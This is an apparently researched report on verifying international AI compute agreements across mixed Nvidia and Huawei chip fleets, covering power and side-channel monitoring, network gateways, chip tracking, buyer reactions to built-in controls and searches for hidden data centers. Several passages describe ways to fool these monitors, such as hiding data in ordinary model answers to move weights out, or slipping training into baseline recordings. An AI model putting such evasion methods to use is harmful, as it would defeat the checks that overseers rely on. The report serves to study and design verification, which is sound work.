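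If each of the 50,000 chips in the example fleet wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the company could hide 10 megabits a second in ordinary answers at a tenth of a bit per token. At that rate, it could send a one-terabyte model out through the gateway in about nine days. A wider tolerance for differences between makers would shorten that time.

There is less evidence about training. In H2's tests, the loss on four types of chip differed from the loss on the A100 by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 percent, but nobody has shown how much cheating a margin of that size could hide. Saving the weights more often would give errors less time to build up in each segment, but it would take more storage.

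### Counting chip-hours and measuring power

Re-running can't reveal work that the company never declared. For that, the Verifier needs an independent estimate of how much the chips did, and the simplest starting point is the number of hours they were running. Baker and colleagues calculate how many of those hours a declared job explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

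Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The Verifier has to assume the company is efficient, because otherwise an efficient company could use the time it saved for hidden work.

A cautious assumption can make an honest company look guilty. In the 96-layer example, 2,000 equipped chips did 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.8 million chip-hours, at 40 percent utilization. A Verifier who assumed 50 percent would conclude that the work needed only 2.2 million chip-hours and that 20 percent of the capacity was unaccounted for.

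The problem is probably worse for domestic chips, given the lack of public tests on large Ascend clusters. If the Ascends achieved 30 percent utilization but the Verifier had to assume they could reach 40 percent, a quarter of their capacity would be unexplained, or 3,000 units in the example fleet. Splitting a job between chips from different makers adds to the uncertainty, because chips in a badly balanced pipeline spend much of their time waiting, as in the MemX test.

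Power meters can show whether a supposedly idle chip was working. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one 16-bit operation on an A100 takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the numbers involved. An 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51. A company could declare 16-bit work, run it on numbers that need little energy, and spend the difference on hidden 8-bit work. Kimpson and colleagues' formula for the most that it could hide is:

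hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (2.19 − 1.10) + spare overhead energy) / 0.51

Overhead, the power a chip draws without computing, varies too. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

With only a power meter and a check of the declared number format, the limit on hidden computation is 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in that format. The limit can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This is a worst case, but a cheating schedule the team built hid 0.41 of a chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

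| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Most that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as two tested kinds of AI computation | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

Everything below the first row requires the Verifier to know the chip's clock speed. Re-running the work barely helps if the Verifier doesn't know the clock speed, and no method for checking it is ready to use.

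The second row also depends on whether the Verifier's chips use the same energy as the company's. The team's measurements on four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 or 3 percent. The team has not compared different makers' chips, but calculates that a plausible difference in energy use would raise the limit from 0.34 to about 0.54.

If 34 percent of the equipped capacity and 54 percent of the domestic capacity were unexplained, the example fleet could hide 13,280 units and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 218 days. That is about as bad as not monitoring the domestic chips at all. The comparison is rough because the A100 figures are shares of peak speed and count 8-bit operations that take very little compute. Still, leaving only 5 or 10 percent unexplained would require conditions close to the most favorable in the table.

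Mixed fleets also let a company hide work by misreporting which server did which job. Baker and colleagues give an example with two different servers. In a given time, the first can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. Suppose power readings can't show which job a server ran. The company gives each server the job it does best, completes 200 operations of each, and declares that it did the opposite. It then has to account for only 100 operations of each job and can hide the rest. The Verifier can prevent this by rejecting declarations that assign work so inefficiently, but it would have to know how fast each type of chip does each job.

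### Recognizing work by its electrical signature

A detailed recording of a chip's current can show what kind of work the chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, collected 1,610 five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, including 680 in which the operator tried to disguise the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's program distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy on kinds of model that were not in its training data.

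Such programs don't always work on new recordings. When Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on a similar H200 setup, one classified all ordinary prompt processing as training, and the other missed the best-hidden training run.

Kimpson's own method needs no examples of forbidden work. The Verifier records the chip's current during each kind of declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. Over 23 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

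This approach helps with a mixed fleet because the Verifier makes its recordings on the company's own chips and doesn't need its own collection of Ascends. But it does need recordings of every declared kind of work. When Kimpson left out recordings of prompt processing, the monitor flagged all prompt processing. Recordings from a single day led the monitor to flag 29 percent of ordinary answer generation on other days. With three types of chip and ten kinds of declared work, inspectors would need 30 sets of recordings, each spread over several days.

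They would also have to watch closely while making the recordings that set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings hid one training run completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. The test covered only a small model, and the declared work never included training, so it doesn't show whether the method could find a forbidden training run on chips that are allowed to train something else.

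*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used a chip's built-in readings of power, temperature and activity, rather than an external probe, to identify training. Its program was 98.2 percent accurate on nine Nvidia chip models. When the program learned from eight of the models, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. When it learned from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data center chips often fell below 50 percent. To get similar results on Ascends, a Verifier would probably need examples from several domestic chips and a reason to trust the readings the Ascends supply.

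### FlexHEG since 2024

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) began with the sealed guard processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed in their 2024 interim report. The guard could read, encrypt or block everything going in or out of the AI chip, so it could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. If somebody opened the enclosure, the guard would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing fuses inside the chip.

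The guard could in principle supervise any maker's chip, but the fuses have to be built into the AI chip from the start, and the enclosure has to fit each maker's boards and cooling. An existing Ascend chip could therefore get only a weaker version.

According to Baker and colleagues, the emphasis has since moved from sealed servers that block forbidden work to network taps that help verify declared work. This makes the idea easier to apply to a mixed fleet, because a tap can record a chip's traffic without controlling the chip. However, a tap can't block any work.

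In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were building an open-source demonstration from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2026 Ansari still listed the sealed guard processor among ideas with no working prototype.

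### What nobody has built or tested

The power and telemetry tests described above all used Nvidia chips. Kimpson and colleagues read power from the A100's own sensor rather than an external meter. They leave open how to extend their limit to a building full of chips, which is harder than adding up the results for each chip because the company chooses how to spread its declared work among the chips.

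Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software but have not built it. The simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single data center link typically carries 100 gigabits. They point out that existing network hardware does similar filtering at that speed, and they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

Installing the devices would also be a large job, because the example fleet would need 50,000 sensors to cover every chip. Using one sensor per rack of 72 chips would reduce that to about 700 but leave more capacity unexplained. The trusted cluster would need enough chips from each maker to repeat the work done on that maker's chips, or emulators that both sides accept.

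Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could already count the domestic chips in a data center, which would give the Verifier the capacity figure for the formula even while most of that capacity remained unexplained.

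## Whether built-in controls push buyers toward chips without them

A built-in control can also change which chips companies buy. Opponents of mandatory controls argue that customers will leave, in four steps:

1. Buyers dislike chips that a foreign government can track or control.
2. They can get adequate chips without the feature.
3. They will therefore buy those chips instead.
4. The controls will then cover a shrinking share of computing power.

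Transformer describes an extreme version, in which foreign governments distrust tracked chips so much that they abandon US technology and the safeguards become superfluous.

Partial switching would also weaken the controls' effect. If the company in the earlier example had replaced a quarter of its 20,000 equipped chips with domestic chips of the same total speed, the equipped share of its computing power would fall from 62.5 to 47 percent. Withdrawing the licences would then make a shared job take 1.88 times as long, instead of 2.67 times.

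### The dispute over the H20

The best-known evidence that buyers object comes from China. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US let sales of Nvidia's H20 resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor security risks" in the chip. According to TRT World, the regulator said unnamed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

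Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2025). Days later, a senior US official said in an interview that Washington was exploring better location tracking and discussing possible software or physical changes to chips (*US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). The official's comments gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about future chips, but they weren't evidence that the H20 had back doors.

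The regulator's claim that the H20 could be tracked was at least technically plausible, since the chip belongs to the same generation as the H100, on which researchers had already demonstrated location checks. But tracking would need the owner's cooperation. Nobody appears to have published evidence for the regulator's other claim, that an H20 can be shut down remotely.

The dispute did not end Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips. In January 2026, Beijing allowed three of the country's largest technology companies to buy H200s, a decision that the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, called a shift in position. The first deliveries followed in August. The H200 is from the same generation as the H20, so a back door in one would be a reason to suspect the other. Either Beijing considered the risk tolerable or the alleged back door was never its main concern.

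The H20 also had no US-mandated tracker, so the dispute shows that suspicion alone can cause trouble for a chip, but not how much worse a real mandate would be.

### Location reports and remote disabling

Objections to remote shutdown often turn up in arguments about location checks, although the two features do very different things:

| Objection | Location reports | Remote disabling or expiring licences |
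|---|---|---|
| A foreign government could stop a working data center | No; a chip that fails a check keeps running | Yes |
| Outsiders learn where the chips are | Yes, roughly | Not necessarily; a licence can name a chip without its location |
| Attackers could exploit the feature | They might learn or fake locations | They might shut down a whole fleet |

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) rejected proposals for hardware that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It accepts optional software, such as the features that find or wipe a lost phone. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarizes the reasoning that users can turn such software off and its makers can fix newly discovered flaws.

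Location software that the owner controls is compatible with this position, and Nvidia later built such software, called Fleet Intelligence. Its November 2026 requirement that foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence is harder to reconcile with the emphasis on user choice, even though the product is still software.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the Act may not be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". Supporters of the bill say it rules out remote disabling, and the fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, calls the clause a prohibition. But the quoted words only establish that the Act doesn't require a kill switch. CSIS describes a draft that banned features that could disable a chip without due process. That draft left slowing chips down, a milder control, for later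 study.

Buyers still have some reason to fear that location tracking will lead to controls that can stop chips from working. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to require both location tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a bill the next year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. A company that expects to use its chips for years has to consider what Congress might require later.

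A location mandate adds little to what Nvidia could already do to a chip. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips accept, so an owner who fears a hidden off-switch already has to trust Nvidia. The mandate would, however, change the owner's estimate of how far the US government is willing to use that control.

### Whether buyers object enough to leave

US industry groups have mostly made this argument on their customers' behalf. In March 2026, John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said the association could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". SIA (2026) warned that rushing to legislate costly, unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to ask for a review of feasibility and technical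 standards first.

The objection to "on-chip mechanisms" is weaker against the version of the bill that the House committee passed in March, which also allows audits. But trust is a separate issue from feasibility. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would create an impression of growing US control over American AI technology. On this view, customers might accept location-verification software that Nvidia chose to offer but reject the same software if Congress required it.

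Honest buyers might also resent paying for a feature that does nothing for them. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that the burden would fall on responsible US firms while smugglers continued to hide behind resellers. He also expects features that "call home" to give attackers a new target. Both concerns are plausible, but Hoefer offers no example of a lost sale, and SIA represents companies that would bear the cost of a mandate.

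Foster's account weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives' private reaction to the bill's requirements was "yeah, of course we can do this," but that they "never put anything in writing." Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

Foster's account is one lawmaker's recollection, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. Better evidence for the same point is that Nvidia already offers software that checks location, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling such software "technically feasible to develop". None of this answers the trust objection, because a feature that works can still put buyers off.

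Some owners don't mind location checks that they control, since by NVIDIA's count Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs while it was still voluntary. But those owners are a biased sample, because they wanted to monitor their own chips and a company with something to hide would have stayed out.

In June, Perlo (2026) reported in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology had also backed the bill. These companies may hope to sell services under the new rules, so their support is little evidence of what chip buyers want.

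### What buyers could switch to

A company can switch only if suitable chips are for sale. Huawei can't get enough fast memory to meet demand, so more orders would not quickly produce more Ascends. By ChinaTalk's count, the average Ascend sold through 2025 had 56 percent of the peak speed of an H100, which is as fast as an H200 by that measure. Replacing 100,000 H200s would therefore take about 180,000 Ascends, a seventh of all those ChinaTalk counted.

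If Chinese factories already sell every chip they make, one company can get more domestic chips only if another gets fewer. If companies refused foreign chips with built-in controls, the domestic share of the national fleet would still rise, but only because the country would have fewer chips in total.

The example company would need 50,000 more domestic chips to replace its 20,000 equipped ones. If it refused the equipped chips and couldn't find replacements, its training would be as slow as if it had bought them and lost their licences. That refusal would be a success for a government that mainly wants to slow Chinese AI, but a Verifier who wanted usage records would not get them.

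Smuggling suggests that many Chinese buyers don't consider domestic chips good enough. By ChinaTalk's count, smuggled chips have half as much computing power as all of China's domestic chips, and with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, they have nearly three-quarters as much. These estimates don't support Nvidia's claim in October that the diversion of controlled US products is "a drop in the bucket" beside China's "ocean of domestic compute".

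Buyers could also avoid the controls by using older Nvidia chips already in China, including smuggled ones. A mandate for new exports wouldn't add controls to those chips, and buyers could switch to them without rewriting any software. The stock is limited and aging, so this option would help buyers most in the first few years.

Domestic chips can also be adequate without matching Nvidia's. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers are adapting to limited hardware, and credits DeepSeek's progress to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. Switching is easiest for inference, where domestic chips already compete. A company that needs to train its largest models soon would lose more from slower chips and months of software work than from most location checks.

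Buyers outside China have worse alternatives. The CAIS Action Fund points out that China can't currently meet world demand for chips. A mandate on all advanced US exports would also cover AMD, so a cloud company in Malaysia couldn't avoid it by switching to another US maker. If the company bought from Huawei, it would have to trust another foreign manufacturer's signing keys. Tom's Hardware warns that other countries might respond to a US mandate with their own requirements, so buyers could be left to choose only which government's control to accept.

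### Separating the feature from export controls and industrial policy

China began moving to domestic chips long before anyone required built-in controls. The US imposed broad export controls in 2022, well before lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, and domestic chips already had about two-fifths of the Chinese market in 2025. Since no law required built-in controls during this shift, they could have contributed to it only if buyers expected them.

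Export controls affect buyers' choices much more directly than built-in controls do, because a company can't choose a chip that nobody is allowed to sell it. Beijing also has its own reasons to promote domestic chips. In 2026, its import approvals and quotas restricted H200s even though they carried no mandatory tracker, and dropping the Chip Security Act would not remove those limits.

Changes in US policy can also make buyers distrust US suppliers. Chatham House gives the example of the Trump administration scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule and relaxing export controls on the H200 while Congress pushed to tighten controls. It advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI technology they don't control. A Gulf or Southeast Asian buyer who followed that advice might buy fewer US chips even if none had built-in controls.

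Supporters of location checks expect Washington to block US chip sales to whole regions where smuggling is common if it can't tell where the chips go. That would give buyers there a stronger reason to choose Chinese technology. By their reasoning, location checks could increase US sales by making regulators more willing to approve them.

This is a good argument for countries such as Malaysia, provided Washington relaxes other controls in return. In November it instead added the remote-access rule, which requires more licences in several of those countries. The argument hardly applies to sales in China. The proposed ban on Blackwell sales, which Faisal identifies as part of the AI Overwatch Act, may pass in the same defense bill as the Chip Security Act. If it does, Chinese companies won't be able to buy new Blackwells legally even if they accept tracking.

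### Purchases that would settle the question

The best test would compare two chips that differ only in the built-in control, sold under the same export rules to buyers who are free to choose. No public purchasing data approximates this comparison. Chip sales to China reflect limits set by both the US and Chinese governments, and even US approvals are a poor guide to demand. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports documents showing that the US administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies, but Beijing let in only part of what Washington allowed.

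Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds could provide a partial test. It doesn't apply to US neoclouds or to AMD's chips, while the remote-access rule covers both makers. Suppose AMD's share of new AI chips rose from 10 to 16 percent at foreign neoclouds and from 10 to 12 percent at US ones. The extra rise of four percentage points at foreign neoclouds would suggest that some foreign customers had switched to avoid Fleet Intelligence. Researchers would have to allow for prices, delivery times and existing contracts, and collect the data before any law extended location checks to AMD.

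That test would not measure how buyers react to remote disabling, which they probably dislike more. Sellers could measure this reaction by offering the same chip with and without an expiring licence and seeing what discount customers demanded for the locked version. If customers wanted only $1,000 off a $30,000 chip, few would accept slower hardware and new software to avoid the licence. A demand for $15,000 off would be much stronger evidence that controls push buyers toward other chips.

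Chinese companies are the hardest to test. Washington would have to offer them both versions, and Beijing would have to let them pick.

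## What an international compute agreement could verify

The US government can set conditions on American chips through export rules, but it can't tell Huawei what to build. The Chinese government could order its own chipmakers and data centers to accept checks under an international agreement. China would want to check American chips and sites in return, so each government would be the Prover for its own fleet and the Verifier for the other's.

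Current built-in features would contribute little to verification at first. According to Ansari, the features a treaty needs most, such as FLOP counters and proof of training, are also the least developed. The main gain from an agreement would be access to places that export rules don't reach, including Chinese chip factories.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Companies would confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The Verifier would then check four claims:

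- The declarations are accurate, so the company really did the training or inference it describes.
- The declared work follows the rules. A model might need to pass a safety test, for example.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- The company has no undeclared clusters.

If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules using a large amount of computing power, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Workload certificates, network taps and repeated computation help verify the first three claims, but they reveal nothing about a cluster that the Verifier doesn't know exists.

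### The weak link

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method it is least likely to be caught using. Suppose the Verifier has a 90 percent chance of detecting a false declaration, a 70 percent chance of detecting a hidden job on declared chips, and a 30 percent chance of detecting a hidden cluster. The government will build a hidden cluster, so the Verifier has only a 30 percent chance of catching it, even if detection of false declarations improves to 99 percent.

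The same reasoning applies to different makers' chips. If a hidden job is easier to detect on H200s than on Huawei Ascends, the cheater will use Ascends, so better security on the H200 won't make detection more likely. It can still limit how much computing power the cheater can use. In the example fleet of 50,000 chips, perfect monitoring of the equipped chips would leave 12,000 of the 32,000 units of computing power for a hidden job.

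Baker and colleagues note that their rule does not account for small violations that add up. Suppose monitoring leaves 2,200 units unexplained in the declared fleet, and the company also hides 5,000 domestic chips, which provide another 2,000 units. Either source alone would take about four years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, but a job that could use both would take less than two. They therefore suggest checking each claim against a stricter limit, such as half the overall one.

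### Three ways to handle chips the other side doesn't trust

**Agreed features in each side's own chips.** Huawei and Nvidia could both build in features that the two governments had approved. The US would then have to trust chips from Chinese factories, and China would have to trust chips that Nvidia designs and Taiwan's TSMC makes. To reduce the need for trust, each side could vet the other's chips. Huawei, for example, would hand over its design files, and inspectors would pick chips at random from the production line, scan their circuits and compare them with the design. If 1 percent of the chips had a back door that the scan could recognize, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

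Baker and colleagues list the comparison between scan and design as an unsolved research problem. Neither company will want to give a rival country the designs, which are also valuable secrets. But altering a chip secretly is hard. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, explained that many people would normally know about a design change because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

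Both sides could instead fit the same jointly vetted external devices, such as network taps and power sensors, to all their AI chips. They would have to trust the factory that makes the devices, but could supervise it together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford University research group, concludes that within a few years this kind of hardware, combined with a data center that both sides have verified, could make it possible to check compliance with rules on data center AI. By ChinaTalk's count, there were about 4.8 million AI chips in China at the end of 2025, so making one sensor per chip would be a huge job.

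If countries cap, store or shut down chips whose use inspectors can't verify, the inspectors only need to count those chips and make sure they stay off or in small groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, includes shutdown as a fallback in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would have countries move AI chips to monitored sites, where permitted work could continue, and switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, if they accepted monitoring.

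| Design | Whose factories the other side must trust | Chips already made | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed features in new chips | The chip designer's and manufacturer's, unless vetting works | Remain unverified until owners replace them | 5.5 to 8 years |
| External devices | The device maker's, under joint supervision | Can keep running with devices attached | 1–2 years for a first version, then installation |
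| Caps, storage or shutdown | Nobody's | Stop, or run in small groups | Days or weeks to find the largest sites; longer to move chips |

New chips would also need the development and rollout periods that Ansari cites. Those estimates assume leading chip firms do the work, so Chinese makers might need longer.

If China shut down all its domestic chips, it would lose about half the AI computing power inside the country. It would presumably demand a similar shutdown from the US. China has no more reason to trust Nvidia's keys than the US has to trust Huawei's, so almost every American AI chip would count as unverified too. A general shutdown is therefore unlikely except in an emergency. External devices look like the best option for existing fleets, with storage for chips that nobody can monitor yet and built-in features for later generations.

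### Counting chips from the factory onward

Preventing chips from disappearing is easier than finding them afterward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centers. One reason is that many small sites can now share a training run, so finding the large sites might not be enough.

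Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from its factory to a monitored data center. TSMC alone makes most of the advanced logic for these chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. A secret factory for leading AI chips isn't feasible at present because it would be too large and complex.

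Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. This is the main difficulty with domestic chips, because China controls its own factories and their owners could keep a second set of records. Inspectors would have to count the silicon wafers going into each factory and the working chips coming out, and watch the staff destroy the rejects. Otherwise the factory could report good chips as defective and send them to a hidden cluster.

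If inspectors knew how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei had received, they could also work out the largest number of Ascend chips it could have made. Stockpiled and smuggled memory would make this limit less reliable.

Once chips leave the factory, the Verifier would need a chain of custody, which is a record of who holds each chip and where until it is destroyed. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting random samples, aided by cameras and hard-to-fake serial numbers. If 2 percent of the registered chips were missing, a random check of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. But inspectors can't sample a chip that was never registered, so the factory count matters more than the later checks.

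A small gap in the count can represent a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk counted about 1.25 million Ascends made by the end of 2025. If inspectors could find only 1.2 million, the missing 50,000 would together be about as fast as 28,000 H100s and could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months. Some of those chips might have failed or been scrapped. For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, starting with a request for an explanation and possibly ending with temporary shutdowns or partial penalties.

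Public estimates are far too rough to detect a gap of that size. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for China's domestic computing power spans more than 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

### Why foreign sellers' records don't help

Nvidia can list its own customers, but it has no record of where Huawei sent its Ascend chips. Huawei has those records, but in an agreement between governments it would be on the side the US was trying to check. Foreign suppliers of memory and chipmaking machines could provide some outside evidence about how many chips China can make, but not about where the finished chips are.

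Even for foreign chips, sellers' records are incomplete. Epoch AI calculates that smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 if smuggling were at the top of its estimated range. Nvidia's records would let investigators trace these chips to a shell company in Malaysia or Singapore, but perhaps no further.

Records also have to cover every country with large clusters. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad. An agreement between only the US and China would therefore leave a large gap unless Malaysia and other host countries joined or the two governments regulated the rentals.

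### Looking for hidden data centers

Satellites can usually find a data center of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that it normally needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

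A site of 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 H100e, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for jobs of different sizes, at 40 percent of full speed:

| Size of site | How visible it is without concealment | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
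|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Very hard to miss | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100e | Usually detectable | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | Much harder to detect | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 H100e | Nothing distinctive outside | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is also thin. It comes from a test of one program, which recognized every data center above that size but missed all four smaller ones.

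Inspectors with access to electricity records could use them to help find data centers, which use a lot of power at a steady rate. But aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. Domestic chips would be somewhat easier to find if they needed more power, and therefore more cooling, than H100s doing the same work.

A government could also hide a data center underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a determined state could probably build one underwater, but that the extra cost and delay would make sense only if secrecy were the main goal. Small underwater microphones and robotic submarines could help find such a data center. For known data centers, Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA method in which inspectors review a building's design and visit during construction to check for hidden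 rooms.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People may be the best source of evidence about hidden domestic chips. A hidden job on declared chips might involve only a few engineers, but a hidden cluster also needs people to falsify factory records, transport the chips, build the site and keep it running. These methods can also start sooner than new hardware. Baker and colleagues count three of them among their six layers of verification, because each could help check all four claims:

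- Whistleblower programs would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and report anything false. Regular meetings with the Verifier in person would make it harder for a government to silence them, and rewards could encourage reports.
- Interviews might reveal contradictions between employees' accounts. The two governments would agree on a narrow set of questions in advance to protect company secrets.
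- Intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA itself has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

A hidden cluster is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 87 percent. With 30 people, it would be 26 percent. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely, so both figures could be much too high.

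Leading AI projects currently involve far more than 30 people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many data center and supplier staff. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a secret project, but it would still need people to build the data center.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising methods for checking the research itself, including a group for identifying covert projects.

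### Estimates of how many chips inspectors could find

The most specific estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that the US and Chinese governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to the article *Introducing Plan A*. The article is about *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group presents as a recommendation, in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040. They start by finding nearly all the world's AI chips and moving them to licensed sites, and each country can send auditors to the other's sites.

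That is a share of chips, so it doesn't mean a 98.5 percent chance of catching a secret project. If 1.5 percent of the AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025 stayed hidden, that would be about 27,000 H100e, close to the computing power of the 50,000 missing Ascends in the earlier example. The hidden share could easily be higher in China, because the estimate relies partly on customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those records are weakest for smuggled chips and don't cover chips from Chinese factories.

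*Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have substantial uncertainty, but that more work could improve the analysis a lot.

Koopmanschap and Barten use ownership records to set a rough upper limit on unaccounted-for chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies (the figures appear to be in H100e). Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for worldwide. A limit of a million H100e is very loose, since a tenth of that could do 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months.

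Neither estimate gives the probability of finding a cluster of domestic chips that the host government is helping to hide, and nobody appears to have published an estimate that does.

### What the proposals would require of domestic chips

Most proposals set rules for AI chips in general, so a domestic chip would have to meet the same requirements as a foreign one. They differ in how much they rely on features that domestic chips lack. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both of which would ban only extremely large training runs. The table shows five of the eight, plus the plan in *AI 2040*:

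| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | What owners of domestic chips would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, mostly at RAND | Not specified | Declare large clusters and their use; allow external devices if the Verifier doesn't trust the chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Report clusters larger than 16 H100s; move chips to monitored sites or accept monitoring in place |
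| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Expiring licences, connection limits and limits on chip production |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a licence needed from 10²⁵ | Inspectors and off-switches |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP, with a licence needed from 10²⁵ | Off-switches, connection limits and production tracking |
| *AI 2040* | Not given as a single figure | Move chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can visit |

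Licences and off-switches would require Huawei and other Chinese makers to redesign their chips or firmware. Baker and colleagues' external devices and MIRI's monitored sites would work with existing chips, so they are better suited to a fleet that is already mixed.

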